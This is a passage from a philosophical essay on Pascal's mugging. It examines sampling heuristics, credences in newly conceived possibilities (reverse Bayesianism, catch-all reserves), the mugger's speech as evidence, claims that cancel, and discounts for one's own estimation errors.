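Others say that a person can leave an offer that looks like Pascal's mugging unanalysed, because analysing it has almost no value beyond the pleasure of a puzzle. To follow this policy, she needs a way to recognise such offers. If she goes by their enormous rewards, she ignores the feature that makes them worth analysing under expected utility theory, and in effect she sets an upper limit on how valuable any outcome can be. She could instead go by the lack of evidence for the stranger's claim, but then her reason for ignoring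 the offer is that the claim deserves a very low credence, rather than that thinking about it takes effort.

Information has no value if it can't change what someone does, so a woman who knows that she will keep her wallet whatever the calculation shows has no practical reason to do it. Yudkowsky did the reasoning and would still have refused, so he may have been such a person. But the woman leaves the calculation undone because she is going to refuse, so she can't defend her refusal, as the objection from limited reasoning would, by pointing out that she never did the calculation. Good's theorem doesn't cover her either, since it assumes that people then choose whatever has the highest expected utility.

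### Deciding from a few imagined outcomes

Some psychologists think that people often decide by sampling, which means imagining a few ways things could turn out and choosing what works best in those. Someone who decides this way may not multiply probabilities by payoffs. Likely outcomes come to mind more often than unlikely ones, so the samples carry information about probability even if the person never puts a number on it.

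Vul, Goodman and colleagues (2014), in *One and Done?*, argue that a very small number of samples, often just one, can be the best use of a person's time. Suppose one of two options is right, and there is a 70% chance that it is the first. Someone who knew this would always choose the first and be right 70% of the time. Someone who imagines a single outcome and acts on it would be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), and three samples would raise this only to about 61%. If imagining an outcome takes as long as acting, the person who stops at one sample makes twice as many decisions as the person who draws three, and nearly twice as many right choices per hour.

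A person who decided about the mugger by sampling possible outcomes would almost certainly refuse, because in the outcomes she sampled he would run off with the wallet. If the probability that he keeps his promise is 10⁻¹⁶, the chance of that outcome appearing in a thousand samples is about 10⁻¹³, or one in ten trillion. At ten samples a second, she would need more than 20 million years to have an even chance of imagining it. She wouldn't have to deliberately round small probabilities down to zero, because she would be very unlikely to consider the outcome at all.

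This is weaker as a justification. Drawing few samples is efficient in the example because a wrong choice does about as much harm whichever option is right. When nearly all the expected value lies in one rare outcome, missing it is by far the worst mistake the agent can make, and the argument for saving time no longer supports plain sampling.

Lieder, Griffiths and Hsu (2018), in *Overrepresentation of Extreme Events in Decision Making Reflects Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*, propose that people sample outcomes by how much is at stake as well as by how probable they are. People then have to correct for having imagined extreme outcomes too often. With only a few samples, the correction is imperfect, which could explain why people overestimate how often extreme events occur. Lieder et al. argue that this bias is worth accepting, because someone with little time to think must not overlook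 the outcomes that matter most.

A simple version of this can be applied to the mugger by weighting each outcome by its probability multiplied by the difference it would make to her. With Pascal's figures, the outcome in which the mugger delivers has a weight of 10⁻¹⁶ × 10¹⁸, or 100. The outcome in which he runs off has a weight of about 1, since it is almost certain and she would lose one day. She would therefore imagine him delivering in about 99% of her samples. After the correction, each of those samples counts as a gain of about 101 days, and each of the others as a loss of about 101 days. Over many samples, the average is the surplus of 99 days that Bostrom's mugger calculated. If she drew just one sample and followed it, she would pay 99 times out of 100.

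Someone who samples like this and still refuses probably has a lower credence than Pascal, or cares less about extra happy days. With a credence of 10⁻²⁰, the weight of the mugger keeping his promise would fall to 0.01, and she would imagine it in only about one sample in a hundred. It is also unclear how a mind could draw samples in these proportions without already having a rough idea of the products it is trying to estimate. Neither method can produce an outcome the person has never thought of, so the mugger's seventh dimension won't come up in her samples until he mentions it.

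## What should an agent believe once it hears a claim it had never considered?

Once the mugger claims to have powers from the seventh dimension, his listener needs a credence in that claim before she can calculate the expected value of paying him. If she had never conceived of such powers, she has no earlier credence in them. The standard theory of learning doesn't supply one, because it only covers how to revise credences people already have.

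### Why ordinary updating gives no answer

The standard rule for learning is conditionalisation. When someone learns that A is true, her new credence in any claim B should be

old credence in "A and B" ÷ old credence in A

Suppose a woman has a credence of 0.4 that tomorrow will be wet and 0.3 that it will be wet and windy. If she learns that it will be wet, her credence in wind becomes 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75. She can't do this with a claim she has never thought of, because she has neither of the credences she would need to divide.

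If we treated the agent's missing credence in the mugger's claim as zero, no evidence could ever raise it. Her credence in the claim and the evidence together would also be zero, and dividing that by her credence in the evidence would still give zero. In Pettigrew's theory, thinking and observing remove worlds from a person's list of possibilities, whereas the mugger's speech adds worlds to it.

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, describe two ways awareness can grow. Someone who expects tonight's film to be a thriller or a comedy may realise that its language could be easy or difficult. This is refinement, because it splits the old possibilities into finer ones. If she realises that the film could be a drama, she adds a new possibility, which is expansion. The mugger's claim looks like an expansion for someone who had assumed that he would either vanish with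 the wallet or come back with some money.

### Has she really never thought of it?

People often have a view about possibilities that have never crossed their minds. In *Awareness growth and dispositional attitudes*, Mahtani (2020) imagines a guest in a flat that Bob shares with his landlord. The guest hears singing in the shower and wonders which of the two it is, until the singer shouts something that reveals a second tenant. A guest on his first visit to what looks like communal housing would be mildly surprised, while a close friend who had stayed there many times would be astonished. Neither had thought of another tenant, so Mahtani argues that their different reactions must come from attitudes they already had without being conscious of them. These attitudes are dispositions to react, or to bet, in a certain way when the subject comes up.

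If these attitudes are credences, conditionalisation can work after all. Many people who hear the mugger are probably in this position. Although the seventh dimension is new to them, they have heard of wizards and would always have refused to bet on meeting one. They weren't attending to the possibility, and whether they should have been depends on what attending to it was worth.

These dispositions are too coarse to determine what an agent should do, though. A person would be about equally astonished by an event whether her credence in it was 10⁻¹² or 10⁻²⁰. But a promise of 10¹⁸ happy days has an expected value of a million days at the higher credence and a hundredth of a day at the lower. Mahtani also doesn't try to extend her account to radically new concepts, so it may not apply to a listener to whom the whole idea is new.

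### A reserve for the unnamed

An agent could set some credence aside in advance for a catch-all, the claim that something other than the possibilities she can name is true. The philosopher Abner Shimony was an early advocate of this idea, in 1970. Suppose the listener starts with a credence of 0.998 that the man will never return, 0.001 that he will return with the money, and 0.001 that something else will happen. When he describes his powers, she can move part of the last 0.001 to his story and leave her other credences unchanged.

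The reserve caps her credence in the story, but the cap is far too high to stop her from handing over her wallet. Her wallet is worth one day to her, so a promise of 10¹⁸ days is worth less than the wallet only if the story gets less than a million-billionth (10⁻¹⁵) of the reserve. She might argue that the reserve covers so many unnamed possibilities that each gets almost nothing, but she can't count them and has no reason to give them equal shares.

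An agent may be able to use her past experience to decide how large the reserve should be. Steele and Stefánsson mention a model by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin in which she bases it on her experience of having overlooked things. If about one stranger in a thousand has done something she could not have imagined, 0.001 is a sensible figure. But she can't work out from this record how to divide the reserve between a stranger who turns out to be filming a comedy show and one who commands another dimension.

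Steele and Stefánsson doubt that a catch-all makes sense to the person who is supposed to have it. To understand "none of the above", she seems to need to grasp every possibility, including those she can't describe. They concede that people can have credences in vague claims, but they see no clear reason why rationality should require everyone to keep a catch-all. De Canson (2024), in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends the standard theory against this kind of attack. On her view, all awareness growth is refinement, in which people come to tell apart possibilities they previously lumped together. If so, the listener always had some credence in a broad claim that covers the mugger's story, but she still has to decide how much of that credence the story deserves.

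### Keeping the old ratios

*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, working paper 2010, journal version 2013) proposes a rule that doesn't require the agent to hold any credence in reserve. When a new possibility appears, the agent lowers its credence in each of the old ones by the same proportion, which keeps the ratios between them unchanged.

Suppose the listener's credence is 0.999 in "he never returns" and 0.001 in "he returns with the money", a ratio of 999 to 1. The mugger then claims to have magic powers. If *q* is her credence that he has them and will keep his promise, the rule gives her these new credences:

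- he never returns: 0.999 × (1 − *q*)
- he returns with the money: 0.001 × (1 − *q*)

When we divide one by the other, (1 − *q*) cancels and the ratio is still 999 to 1. The rule is called "reverse" Bayesianism because conditionalisation would undo it. If she later ruled out the magic, her probabilities would return to 0.999 and 0.001.

The rule doesn't fix *q*, and her decision turns on *q*:

| Credence in the magic promise | He never returns | He returns with the money | Expected happy days from the magic promise |
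|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | just under 0.999 | just under 0.001 | 0.01 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | just under 0.999 | just under 0.001 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.8991 | 0.0009 | 10¹⁷ |

All three rows are consistent with reverse Bayesianism. If she maximises expected utility and her scale of value has no upper limit, she should keep her wallet in the case shown in the top row and hand it over in the other two.

Karni and Vierø derive the rule from an assumption about preferences. If two acts would have the same result in every newly discovered possibility, the discovery shouldn't change which of them the agent prefers. This is reasonable for choosing between a side bet that the man will vanish and one that he will bring the money, when both bets are void if he turns out to be a magician. But the assumption doesn't apply to the agent's choice between paying and refusing, because they have very different results if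 the magic is real.

The theory also covers a listener who had thought of magic and considered it impossible. Karni and Vierø give the example of French doctors in Panama who stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away. The water bred the mosquitoes that carried yellow fever, a link the doctors did not suspect. Under conditionalisation, a credence of zero can never rise, but Karni and Vierø allow it to rise when someone discovers such a link. The old ratios again stay the same, though the theory doesn't determine how far the credence should rise.

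They acknowledge this gap and argue that it is no worse than one in the standard theory, which doesn't say what credences to start with either. That defence of the rule is fair, but it doesn't tell the mugger's listener what to believe. Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021), in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, ask what else would determine all the new credences. They mainly propose assuming that the result of one act is independent of the result of any other. Suppose the listener also has a raffle ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning. Her credence that paying the mugger will bring the happy days *and* that the ticket will win should then be *q* ÷ 100, but she still needs to know *q* to calculate it.

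### When a new idea changes the old ratios

Steele and Stefánsson argue that becoming aware of a new possibility may change the relative probabilities of those an agent had already considered. Suppose a man sees his partner enter his best friend's house on an evening when she had said she would be working late. He becomes convinced that the two are having an affair and are not just warm friends. Then someone suggests that they may be planning his surprise party, which had not occurred to him. He now thinks an affair less likely, relative to a warm friendship, than he did before. This seems perfectly rational, but it breaks the rule that those relative probabilities should stay the same.

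They give a similar example for refinement. The person wondering about tonight's film realises that its language could be easy or difficult. She thinks the cinema's owner is simple-minded, so she expects easy language, which she associates with thrillers. She so becomes more confident that the film is a thriller than a comedy, although she had considered both from the start.

Defenders of the rule could say that her failure was one of logic, because she already knew about the owner and should have drawn the conclusion earlier. Steele and Stefánsson answer that she couldn't have, because she lacked the idea of a language level. Another defence is that "the film is a thriller" becomes a different proposition once she has the new idea, so the ratio between the probabilities of the original propositions never changed. Steele and Stefánsson reply that this saves the rule but removes most of its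 interest.

A defender could also split the episode into two steps. First the person's awareness grows and her ratios stay the same, and then she learns something that changes them. Steele and Stefánsson think the second step would be an odd, spontaneous event with nothing to explain it. But the mugger's listener has just heard an extraordinary story, and that explains the change. She may reasonably think that someone who claims powers from another dimension is more likely to be a crook than someone who offers to come back with money. Her ratio could then rise from 999:1 to, say, 99,999:1.

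Some later models allow for both steps. In *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019), a person extends her credences to the new possibilities and then conditionalises on whatever she has learned. The ratios between her old credences are guaranteed to stay the same only if she has learned nothing else. In *Dynamic Awareness*, Halpern and Piermont (2020) note that telling someone something can inform her and expand her awareness at once. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) generalise the original theory so that a discovery can also rule out old possibilities.

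Mahtani thinks no formal restriction will rescue the rule, because two cases can start with credences that have exactly the same structure and still call for different responses. In the shower example, the guest starts with a credence of 0.5 that the landlord is singing and 0.5 that Bob is. Bob is the only tenant the guest knows of, so the guest's credence that the singer is a tenant is also 0.5. When the guest thinks of another tenant, it seems right to keep the landlord and Bob equally likely, perhaps at a third each, which raises the credence that the singer is a tenant to two thirds. Now suppose someone is about to see a fair ten-pence coin tossed and believes that the tails side always shows a lion. She then learns that some coins show Stonehenge instead. She should keep heads and tails at 0.5 each and divide the 0.5 for tails between the lion and Stonehenge.

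Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, replies that we need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can say how she should extend her credences to the new set.

The mugger's listener faces this problem too. She could regard magic as one more way for him to keep his word, as Stonehenge is one more way for a coin to show tails. If her credence that he would keep his word was 0.001, her credence that he will keep it by magic can be at most 0.001. Or she could regard the magic as a rival to everything she had considered, like the other tenant, and take credence from all her old possibilities. The choice changes the upper limit on her credence in the story, but either way that credence could be far above 10⁻¹⁸ or far below it.

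### What the mugger's speech is evidence of

People often believe very improbable things because someone tells them. Suppose a lottery has ten million tickets, and a newspaper reports that number 4,817,203 has won. The newspaper prints a wrong number 1% of the time, and each wrong number is equally likely. Before the report, the chance that this ticket would win was one in ten million, but a reader can now be 99% confident that it won.

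Suppose a man who wants a loan says his lottery ticket has won. If one ticket in 10 million wins and 1% of people with losing tickets would tell this lie, there are about 100,000 potential liars for every winner, so his listener's credence should be only about one in 100,000. His claim is weaker evidence than a newspaper report of the winning number, because a liar would name his own ticket, while a newspaper error could produce any wrong number.

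The mugger resembles the man with the ticket. He chose his claim because its stakes are large enough to get someone to hand over a wallet. In the comments under Yudkowsky's post, one reader argues that the threat is some evidence he will carry it out, because people keep their word more often than chance would predict. Another replies that the mugger claims not to be an ordinary person. If that is true, what we know about ordinary people may not apply to him, and if it is false, he has already told an outrageous lie for profit.

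His speech can still raise her credence, but only by a limited factor. Learning that he has said this multiplies the odds of his claim by

probability that he would say it if it were true ÷ probability that he would say it if it were false

The probability that the stranger would make this speech if his story were true can't be more than 1. If one ordinary stranger in a million would invent such a story, the speech can multiply the odds that it is true by at most a million. For the agent to have a credence of 10⁻¹⁶ after the speech, she would need a credence of at least 10⁻²² before it. If the idea is new to her, she has to work out now what that earlier credence should have been.

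The size of the promise may also be evidence. A commenter argues that someone who could destroy a vast population would do better to exaggerate and ask for more money, and that once a figure is too large to check, it no longer matters. Another answers that someone able to kill 3^^^3 people has no need to exaggerate. If frauds are more inclined than genuine magicians to name enormous figures, her credence should fall as the promise grows. But this doesn't show that it should fall by a factor of a thousand when the promise rises from 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ days, as it must to offset the increase.

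### Do opposite claims cancel?

The mugger has put only one strange possibility into his listener's head, but she can easily think of its opposite. Perhaps there is an Operator of the Seventh Dimension who gives 10¹⁸ happy days only to people who *keep* their wallets. Nobody has voiced this claim, but it may be just as probable. If *p* is her credence in the mugger's claim and *r* is her credence in the opposite one, the expected gain from paying is

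(*p* − *r*) × 10¹⁸ − 1

happy days, where the 1 is for the wallet. If *p* and *r* are equal, the huge numbers cancel and she should refuse.

A commenter under Yudkowsky's post makes the same point about typing. Typing QWERTYUIOP might cause almost infinite suffering in some world beyond ours. But we have no more reason to expect it to cause such suffering than to prevent it, so nobody has a reason to avoid typing it.

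The two probabilities are unlikely to be exactly equal, but for a promise of 10¹⁸ days they don't have to be. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁶, she should keep her wallet as long as *r* is more than 99% of *p*. The allowed gap shrinks as the promise grows. At 10²¹ days, *r* has to be more than 99.999% of *p*, and with 3^^^^3 lives at stake, practically no gap is allowed.

For the typist, equal probabilities are plausible because she has no evidence either way. The mugger's listener has his word as evidence, and even very weak testimony can make the probabilities unequal. Suppose she thinks that a genuine Operator who makes this speech is 51% likely to mean what he says and 49% likely to do the reverse. Then *r* is about 96% of *p*. If *p* is 10⁻¹⁶, paying has an expected gain of about 2.9 days after subtracting the one day the wallet is worth.

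She might instead suspect that an Operator would make the offer as a test and reward people who refuse. In that case *r* is larger than *p*, and refusing is by far the better choice. But the loss of her wallet would then hardly matter to her decision. She would be refusing because of a guess about the psychology of beings from another dimension, which is a reason few people who refuse would give.

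Considering the opposite claim is still worthwhile, because the mugger chose what she became aware of. Karni and Vierø's examples of growing awareness include the discovery of the New World and the invention of sound recording. Nobody arranged those discoveries to make one option look better. A listener who adds only the claim she has heard in effect sets *r* to zero. She can quickly correct this by reversing the mugger's condition. But she can't list all the other claims he might have made, and she may have no idea whether together they favour paying or refusing. Standard expected utility theory still requires her to have a precise credence in each one she considers.

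### Preparing for the unforeseen

Someone who knows she will be surprised could allow for this before she meets a mugger. Karni and Vierø (2016) give an agent both a credence that she will discover some result she can't currently imagine and a utility for that result. *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility* (2024) models a person's credence that the next object she samples will be of a new kind. For example, a naturalist on an unexplored island might expect one butterfly in ten to belong to a species nobody has described.

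In *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees*, Hammond (2026) uses decision trees, diagrams in which each choice or chance event branches into what could follow. People have to cut some branches short because they can't analyse them fully, and the tree may also grow in ways that nobody could have drawn beforehand. Hammond doesn't assume that a complete list of possibilities exists, even one that only the theorist can see. In Hammond's example, an agency plans to deepen a village well. After weighing the costs and benefits, it may realise that the well could lower the water table under neighbouring villages, and then it has to decide whether to pay for a geological survey.

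A short-sighted agent ignores the possibility of such surprises and has to replace her plan after each one. Hammond recommends that she give every branch she cuts short a number, her best estimate of how good that branch will turn out to be in hindsight. A chess program does something similar when it stops looking ahead and scores the position it has reached. He suggests these estimates may also help justify the precautionary principle, the disputed rule that we should guard against serious harm before we have proof of it.

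This is good advice when the stakes are ordinary. Suppose a woman can earn an extra £50 by locking up her savings for a year. She thinks there is a 10% chance that something she can't foresee will make having the money at hand worth £1,000. Keeping her savings accessible is then worth £100 to her, so she should give up the £50. She doesn't need to know what the surprise will be, because she can judge from past years how often surprises happen and how much they tend to matter.

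She has no such record for surprises on the mugger's scale. If her scale of value has no upper limit, a one-in-a-million chance of gaining 10¹⁸ happy days in some unforeseen way has an expected value of 10¹² happy days, and preparing for it could take priority over everything else in her life. An estimate of this kind also wouldn't settle whether she should pay. Unforeseen things could happen whether she pays or refuses, so she would need to know which choice would lead to better ones.

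She could also commit in advance never to pay a mugger. Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness*, discuss what should happen to a commitment when an agent thinks of something that would have changed it. They are concerned with advanced AI systems that might rush into commitments before thinking of everything relevant. An "updateless" agent sticks to the plan that looked best by its original credences, whatever it learns later. An open-minded updateless agent that becomes aware of a new possibility revises those original credences to include it, then checks whether the plan still looks best.

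On this approach, a woman who made her resolution with only ordinary frauds in mind would have to reconsider it when she first heard of the seventh dimension. Her resolution would survive if she then gave the mugger's promise a credence of 10⁻²⁰, but not if she gave it 10⁻¹⁶ and her scale of value was unlimited. A mugger who failed to persuade her could make her reconsider again by describing another possibility she had never thought of.

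## May someone who has made the calculation refuse because it could be wrong?

Someone who has multiplied her credence in the mugger's story by the payoff he promises may still suspect a mistake. The multiplication is easy to check, so she will mostly doubt the credence. On Bostrom's figures, paying brings an expected 100 happy days, and her wallet is worth one. If she thinks there is a 90% chance that these figures are worthless and that paying would bring her nothing, paying still brings an expected 10 days. Refusing is better only if she is more than 99% sure that the figures are worthless, and the mugger can then promise more.

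With a fixed discount for error, the mugger can therefore still succeed by promising more. She needs a discount that grows with the promise, or a reason not to act on such calculations at all, if she is to keep her wallet whatever he promises.

### Planning around one's own mistakes

In Russell's sequel to Bostrom's dialogue, Pascal expects to meet more muggers and decides in advance how to treat them, allowing for the mistakes he is likely to make. Suppose two kinds of mugger are equally common. On Pascal's evidence, one kind has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ of being honest and the other 10⁻²⁰. Pascal can't tell them apart and is equally likely to guess either figure for either kind. Each mugger asks Pascal for his guess, then promises enough happy days that, based on that guess, the expected return for handing over the wallet is 1.5 happy days.

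Since the guess has nothing to do with which kind of mugger he has met, Pascal should plan with the same probability after either guess:

½ × 10⁻¹⁶ + ½ × 10⁻²⁰ ≈ 5 × 10⁻¹⁷

| Pascal's guess | Days the mugger promises | What the offer seems worth | What it is worth by Pascal's plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 1.5 days | 0.75 days |
| 10⁻²⁰ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ | 1.5 days | just over 7,500 days |

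The wallet is worth one day, so Pascal should plan to refuse the muggers who seem more honest and pay those who seem less honest. This follows from the way the mugger sets his offer, even though it looks absurd. A guess of 10⁻¹⁶ is about twice as high as it should be. A guess of 10⁻²⁰ is about 5,000 times too low, and the mugger has promised 10,000 times as many days to make up for the lower guess. In general, a surprisingly low estimate is more likely to be an underestimate, so a bet that looks barely worthwhile at that estimate is probably much better.

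Pascal objects that if he knew his guesses were random, he would ignore them and keep a credence of 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ throughout. An offer that seemed worth 1.5 days would then really be worth that much, and he should accept it. His friend Arnauld answers that Pascal may also make mistakes when he corrects his guesses. But if Pascal can correct them perfectly, he has no errors left to allow for, so doubt gives him no reason to refuse.

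Even when the plan calls for refusal, it gives Pascal little protection. When he guesses a probability of 10⁻¹⁶, an offer that seems worth 100 days, like the one in Bostrom's dialogue, is still worth 50. He has a reason to refuse that offer only if his estimates are, on average, more than 100 times too high.

### Errors of several orders of magnitude

Russell's second model is meant to show how such large overestimates could arise. Pascal now makes errors in the exponent, so he is as likely to overestimate a probability tenfold as to underestimate it tenfold. These errors don't cancel when he calculates expected utility, because a tenfold overestimate adds more than a tenfold underestimate takes away. For example, the average of 10⁻¹⁶, 10⁻¹⁵ and 10⁻¹⁴ is 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, well above the middle figure.

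To work out how far Pascal should correct an estimate, we also need to know what he expected beforehand. Russell gives him a prior for the exponent, a bell curve centred on −16 with a standard deviation of 2. Pascal is therefore about 95% confident that the right probability lies between 10⁻²⁰ and 10⁻¹². His errors follow another bell curve, with a standard deviation of 3. If he estimates a probability of 10ᵉ, the standard formula for combining the two curves puts the most likely exponent at

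(9 × (−16) + 4 × *e*) ÷ 13

The prior gets more weight because it has the narrower spread. For an estimate of 10⁻¹², the formula gives an exponent of about −14.8, which would be a heavy discount on its own. But Pascal is still unsure of the probability by more than one and a half orders of magnitude either way, and expected utility depends on the average probability, which is far above the median. Correcting for this adds 3.19 to the exponent, so the estimate of 10⁻¹² should count as about 10⁻¹¹·⁶, which is 2.6 times higher.

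Russell's draft instead has Pascal cut this estimate by a factor of 225. That does not follow from the prior it states, but it does follow, to within rounding, if the prior is centred on 10⁻²⁰. The two priors lead to very different plans:

| Pascal's estimate | Correction with a prior centred on 10⁻¹⁶ | Correction with a prior centred on 10⁻²⁰ |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁰ | divide by 9 | divide by 5,400 |
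| 10⁻¹² | multiply by 2.6 | divide by 220 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | multiply by 1,500 | multiply by 2.6 |
| 10⁻²⁰ | multiply by 900,000 | multiply by 1,500 |

With the lower prior, if Pascal estimates a probability of 10⁻¹², he should refuse an offer that seems worth 100 days and accept one that seems worth 1,000. With the higher prior, he should accept both. If he estimates 10⁻¹⁶, as he does in Bostrom's dialogue, allowing for error makes the mugger's offer more attractive under either prior.

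Russell's main conclusion still holds with the changed figures. Every correction in the table is finite, so for any estimate there is a promise large enough that Pascal should plan to pay. Allowing for error changes how large that promise has to be.

Scaling down a probability by a finite factor is more useful when nobody is raising the promised reward to offset it. Russell imagines donors choosing between nets that protect children from fever and a speculative project that would help far more people if it worked. If the donors tend to overestimate very small chances, scaling down their estimates could rightly change their choice. The same correction will sometimes make people ignore a true warning. Suppose villagers could spend £1,000 on sandbags to prevent £1 million of flood damage, which is worth doing if the chance of a flood is above 1 in 1,000. They estimate 1 in 200, divide by ten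 because they usually exaggerate such dangers by that much, and decide not to buy the sandbags because the result is only 1 in 2,000. If they are right about their record, this is the best policy on average, though it will leave them unprotected if a flood comes.

### Doubt can raise a tiny probability

Safety assessments are a more familiar case where doubt makes an unlikely outcome more probable. In *Probing the Improbable* (2008), Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg point out that a scientific risk assessment gives the probability of a disaster assuming its main argument is correct. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is, the possibility of a flaw adds a risk of one in 10 million, which is 100 times the risk in the report.

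*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that some people feared could destroy the Earth. It argues that the upper limit on the risk comes mostly from the chance that the safety assessment is mistaken. That chance is hardly negligible, given research it cites that found flawed statistical results in one in ten articles in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*.

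Doubting her own reasoning can give someone more reason to hand the mugger her wallet. Suppose she arrives at a credence of 10⁻²⁰, which makes a promise of 10¹⁸ days worth only a hundredth of a day. She then allows a 1 in 1,000 chance that the right credence was 10⁻¹⁴. This possibility alone makes the promise worth 10 days, so she should hand over the wallet.

Ord and colleagues consider the objection that their argument would prohibit everything, because nobody can disprove that dropping a pencil will lead to catastrophe. We can answer that holding on to the pencil might be just as dangerous. A similar answer works for the mugger only if opposite claims about his powers cancel out. If they don't, a person who takes warnings seriously because her reasoning might be wrong has to take the mugger seriously for the same reason.

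### Shrinking claims that have little support

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed a discount that grows with the size of the claim in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). He gives the example of choosing between a restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and one with 200 averaging 4.75, where most people would sensibly trust the second score more. The website BeerAdvocate adjusts for this by adding ten imaginary reviews of 3.66 stars, the site's average, to each beer's real ones. A beer with three five-star reviews then scores 3.97, while a beer with a hundred of them scores 4.88.

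Karnofsky treats the value of an action in a similar way. What experience has taught a person about how much her actions achieve takes the place of the imaginary reviews. In his example, this prior is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, in whatever units she likes. Someone then claims that an action is worth *X*, but so roughly that the true figure could easily be 0 or 2*X*. Karnofsky gives this claim an error with a standard deviation of *X*. To combine the prior and the claim, he weights each by 1 divided by the square of its standard deviation:

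(1 × 0 + (1 ÷ *X*²) × *X*) ÷ (1 + 1 ÷ *X*²) = *X* ÷ (*X*² + 1)

A claimed value of 1 counts as 0.5, a claimed value of 10 as about 0.1, and a claimed value of 1,000 as about 0.001, so the mugger's promise is worth less as it gets larger. Karnofsky contrasts this with giving the calculation a 99.99% chance of being completely wrong. That still leaves 0.0001 times the claimed value, which rises with the promise, even though the discount sounds cautious.

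With this formula she would refuse the mugger whatever he promised, but only because of the prior. A bell curve gives almost no probability to values far from its centre. If the unit is one happy day, the chance that an action is worth more than nine days is about 10⁻¹⁹, and the chance that it is worth 10¹⁸ days is far smaller. Someone with this prior would never have the credence of 10⁻¹⁶ that led Bostrom's Pascal to hand over his wallet. She refuses because she finds the mugger's story far less credible than Pascal does, and her doubts about the calculation add little.

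Ord, commenting under the post, agreed that people should adjust rough estimates towards their priors but said that a bell curve is the wrong prior for the mugger, even if we draw it over powers of ten. He didn't explain why there. With a different prior, the adjustment can raise the value of paying. Suppose a woman gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁶ to paying being worth 10¹⁸ days, and otherwise expects it to be worth nothing. Like Karnofsky, she treats the mugger's claim as an estimate with an error as large as the claim itself. The claim is then about 1.6 times as likely if the reward is real as if it isn't. Her credence therefore rises slightly, and the expected value of paying rises from 100 days to about 165.

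Karnofsky's method allows good evidence to overcome the prior, which matters when an unlikely warning is true. If someone measured a value of 1,000 with an error of only 1, a person with his prior would estimate it at 500 after that one measurement. She needs much more evidence when it is rough. If many people independently make equally rough estimates of the same value *X*, her own estimate will reach half of *X* only after *X*² of them have done so, which means 100 estimates for a value of 10 and a million for a value of 1,000. People who warn of a disaster unlike anything in her experience may be unable to supply that much evidence in time.

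Karnofsky admits that an overly strong prior amounts to ignoring new evidence. He also says he trusts his intuitions about these cases more than the formula, and would probably keep them if the formula turned out to be flawed. In the case of charities, he argues on practical grounds that donors who accept rough estimates at face value have little reason to pay for investigation, and that charities then have little reason to be open about their results. The mugger's listener could make the same complaint, since acting on an unsupported claim gives the mugger no reason to offer proof.

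GiveWell's *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty* goes further and suggests that people should hesitate more when they are less sure of the reasoning behind an action. It rejects the view that they can adjust a probability for their doubts and then act on it like any other. But expected utility theory implies that they can. Once the woman has lowered her credence to allow for a possible mistake, she would count the same doubt twice if she hesitated further.

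### Probabilities too small to estimate

Another proposal is to ignore probabilities too small for people to reason about reliably. *Why the standard EV Maximization technique is a problem*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the cut-off a "noise floor" and sets it at 10⁻⁴. It links the proposal to the fact that people are not logically omniscient. It argues that below the floor, a conclusion depends too heavily on the exact figures used.

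One of its examples is a project that would create a flourishing future for 3^^^3 people, and whose chance of success might be 1 in 3^^^3 or 1 in 3^^3. The project helps one person on average if the chance is 1 in 3^^^3, but an unimaginable number if it is 1 in 3^^3. Nobody could tell by introspection which figure better describes her confidence, so it seems foolish to let the choice between them decide where a donation goes.

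This is a good reason to distrust any single answer, but it doesn't show that zero is the right probability to use. Zero is also an exact figure, and the decision is just as sensitive to it. The floor also gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on Pascal's mugging notes that a risk of 1 in 100 per century is also a risk of about 1 in 5 billion per minute. With a floor of 10⁻⁴, a government that reviewed this risk once a century would act on it, while one that reviewed it every month would always ignore it. Hiller and Hasan's mugger makes a similar point by threatening violence. The chance that he will knock Pascal out in any particular quadrillionth of a second is tiny, but Pascal still has good reason to step back.

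We could add up the risks from all the moments before applying the floor, which would save Pascal from being knocked out. But some total risks are still below 10⁻⁴. Suppose engineers have good evidence that a dam has a 1 in 20,000 chance of failing before its replacement opens, and that 100,000 people would die if it did. That is an expected loss of five lives, yet under a strict floor the town should do nothing. A defender could make an exception for the dam because the engineers' figure is reliable, but the decision would then depend on the quality of the evidence rather than on the size of the probability itself.

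A person who can't estimate a probability might also decline to name one. In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal will say only that the mugger has at most one chance in 10 quadrillion of keeping whatever promise he makes. When the mugger asks for a lower limit above zero, Pascal refuses, because the mugger could then think of a reward less likely than that. He compares this to a game of naming the highest number, which whoever goes second can always win.

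Pascal is right that he can give every promise a positive credence even if no positive number is below them all. The fractions ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on are all positive, but they come as close to zero as we like. So he doesn't contradict himself by refusing to name a lower limit before he hears the offer. The mugger replies that Pascal's only motive for refusing is to keep his wallet, and asks what else he would refuse to give probabilities for. Pascal concedes that he has no good answer.

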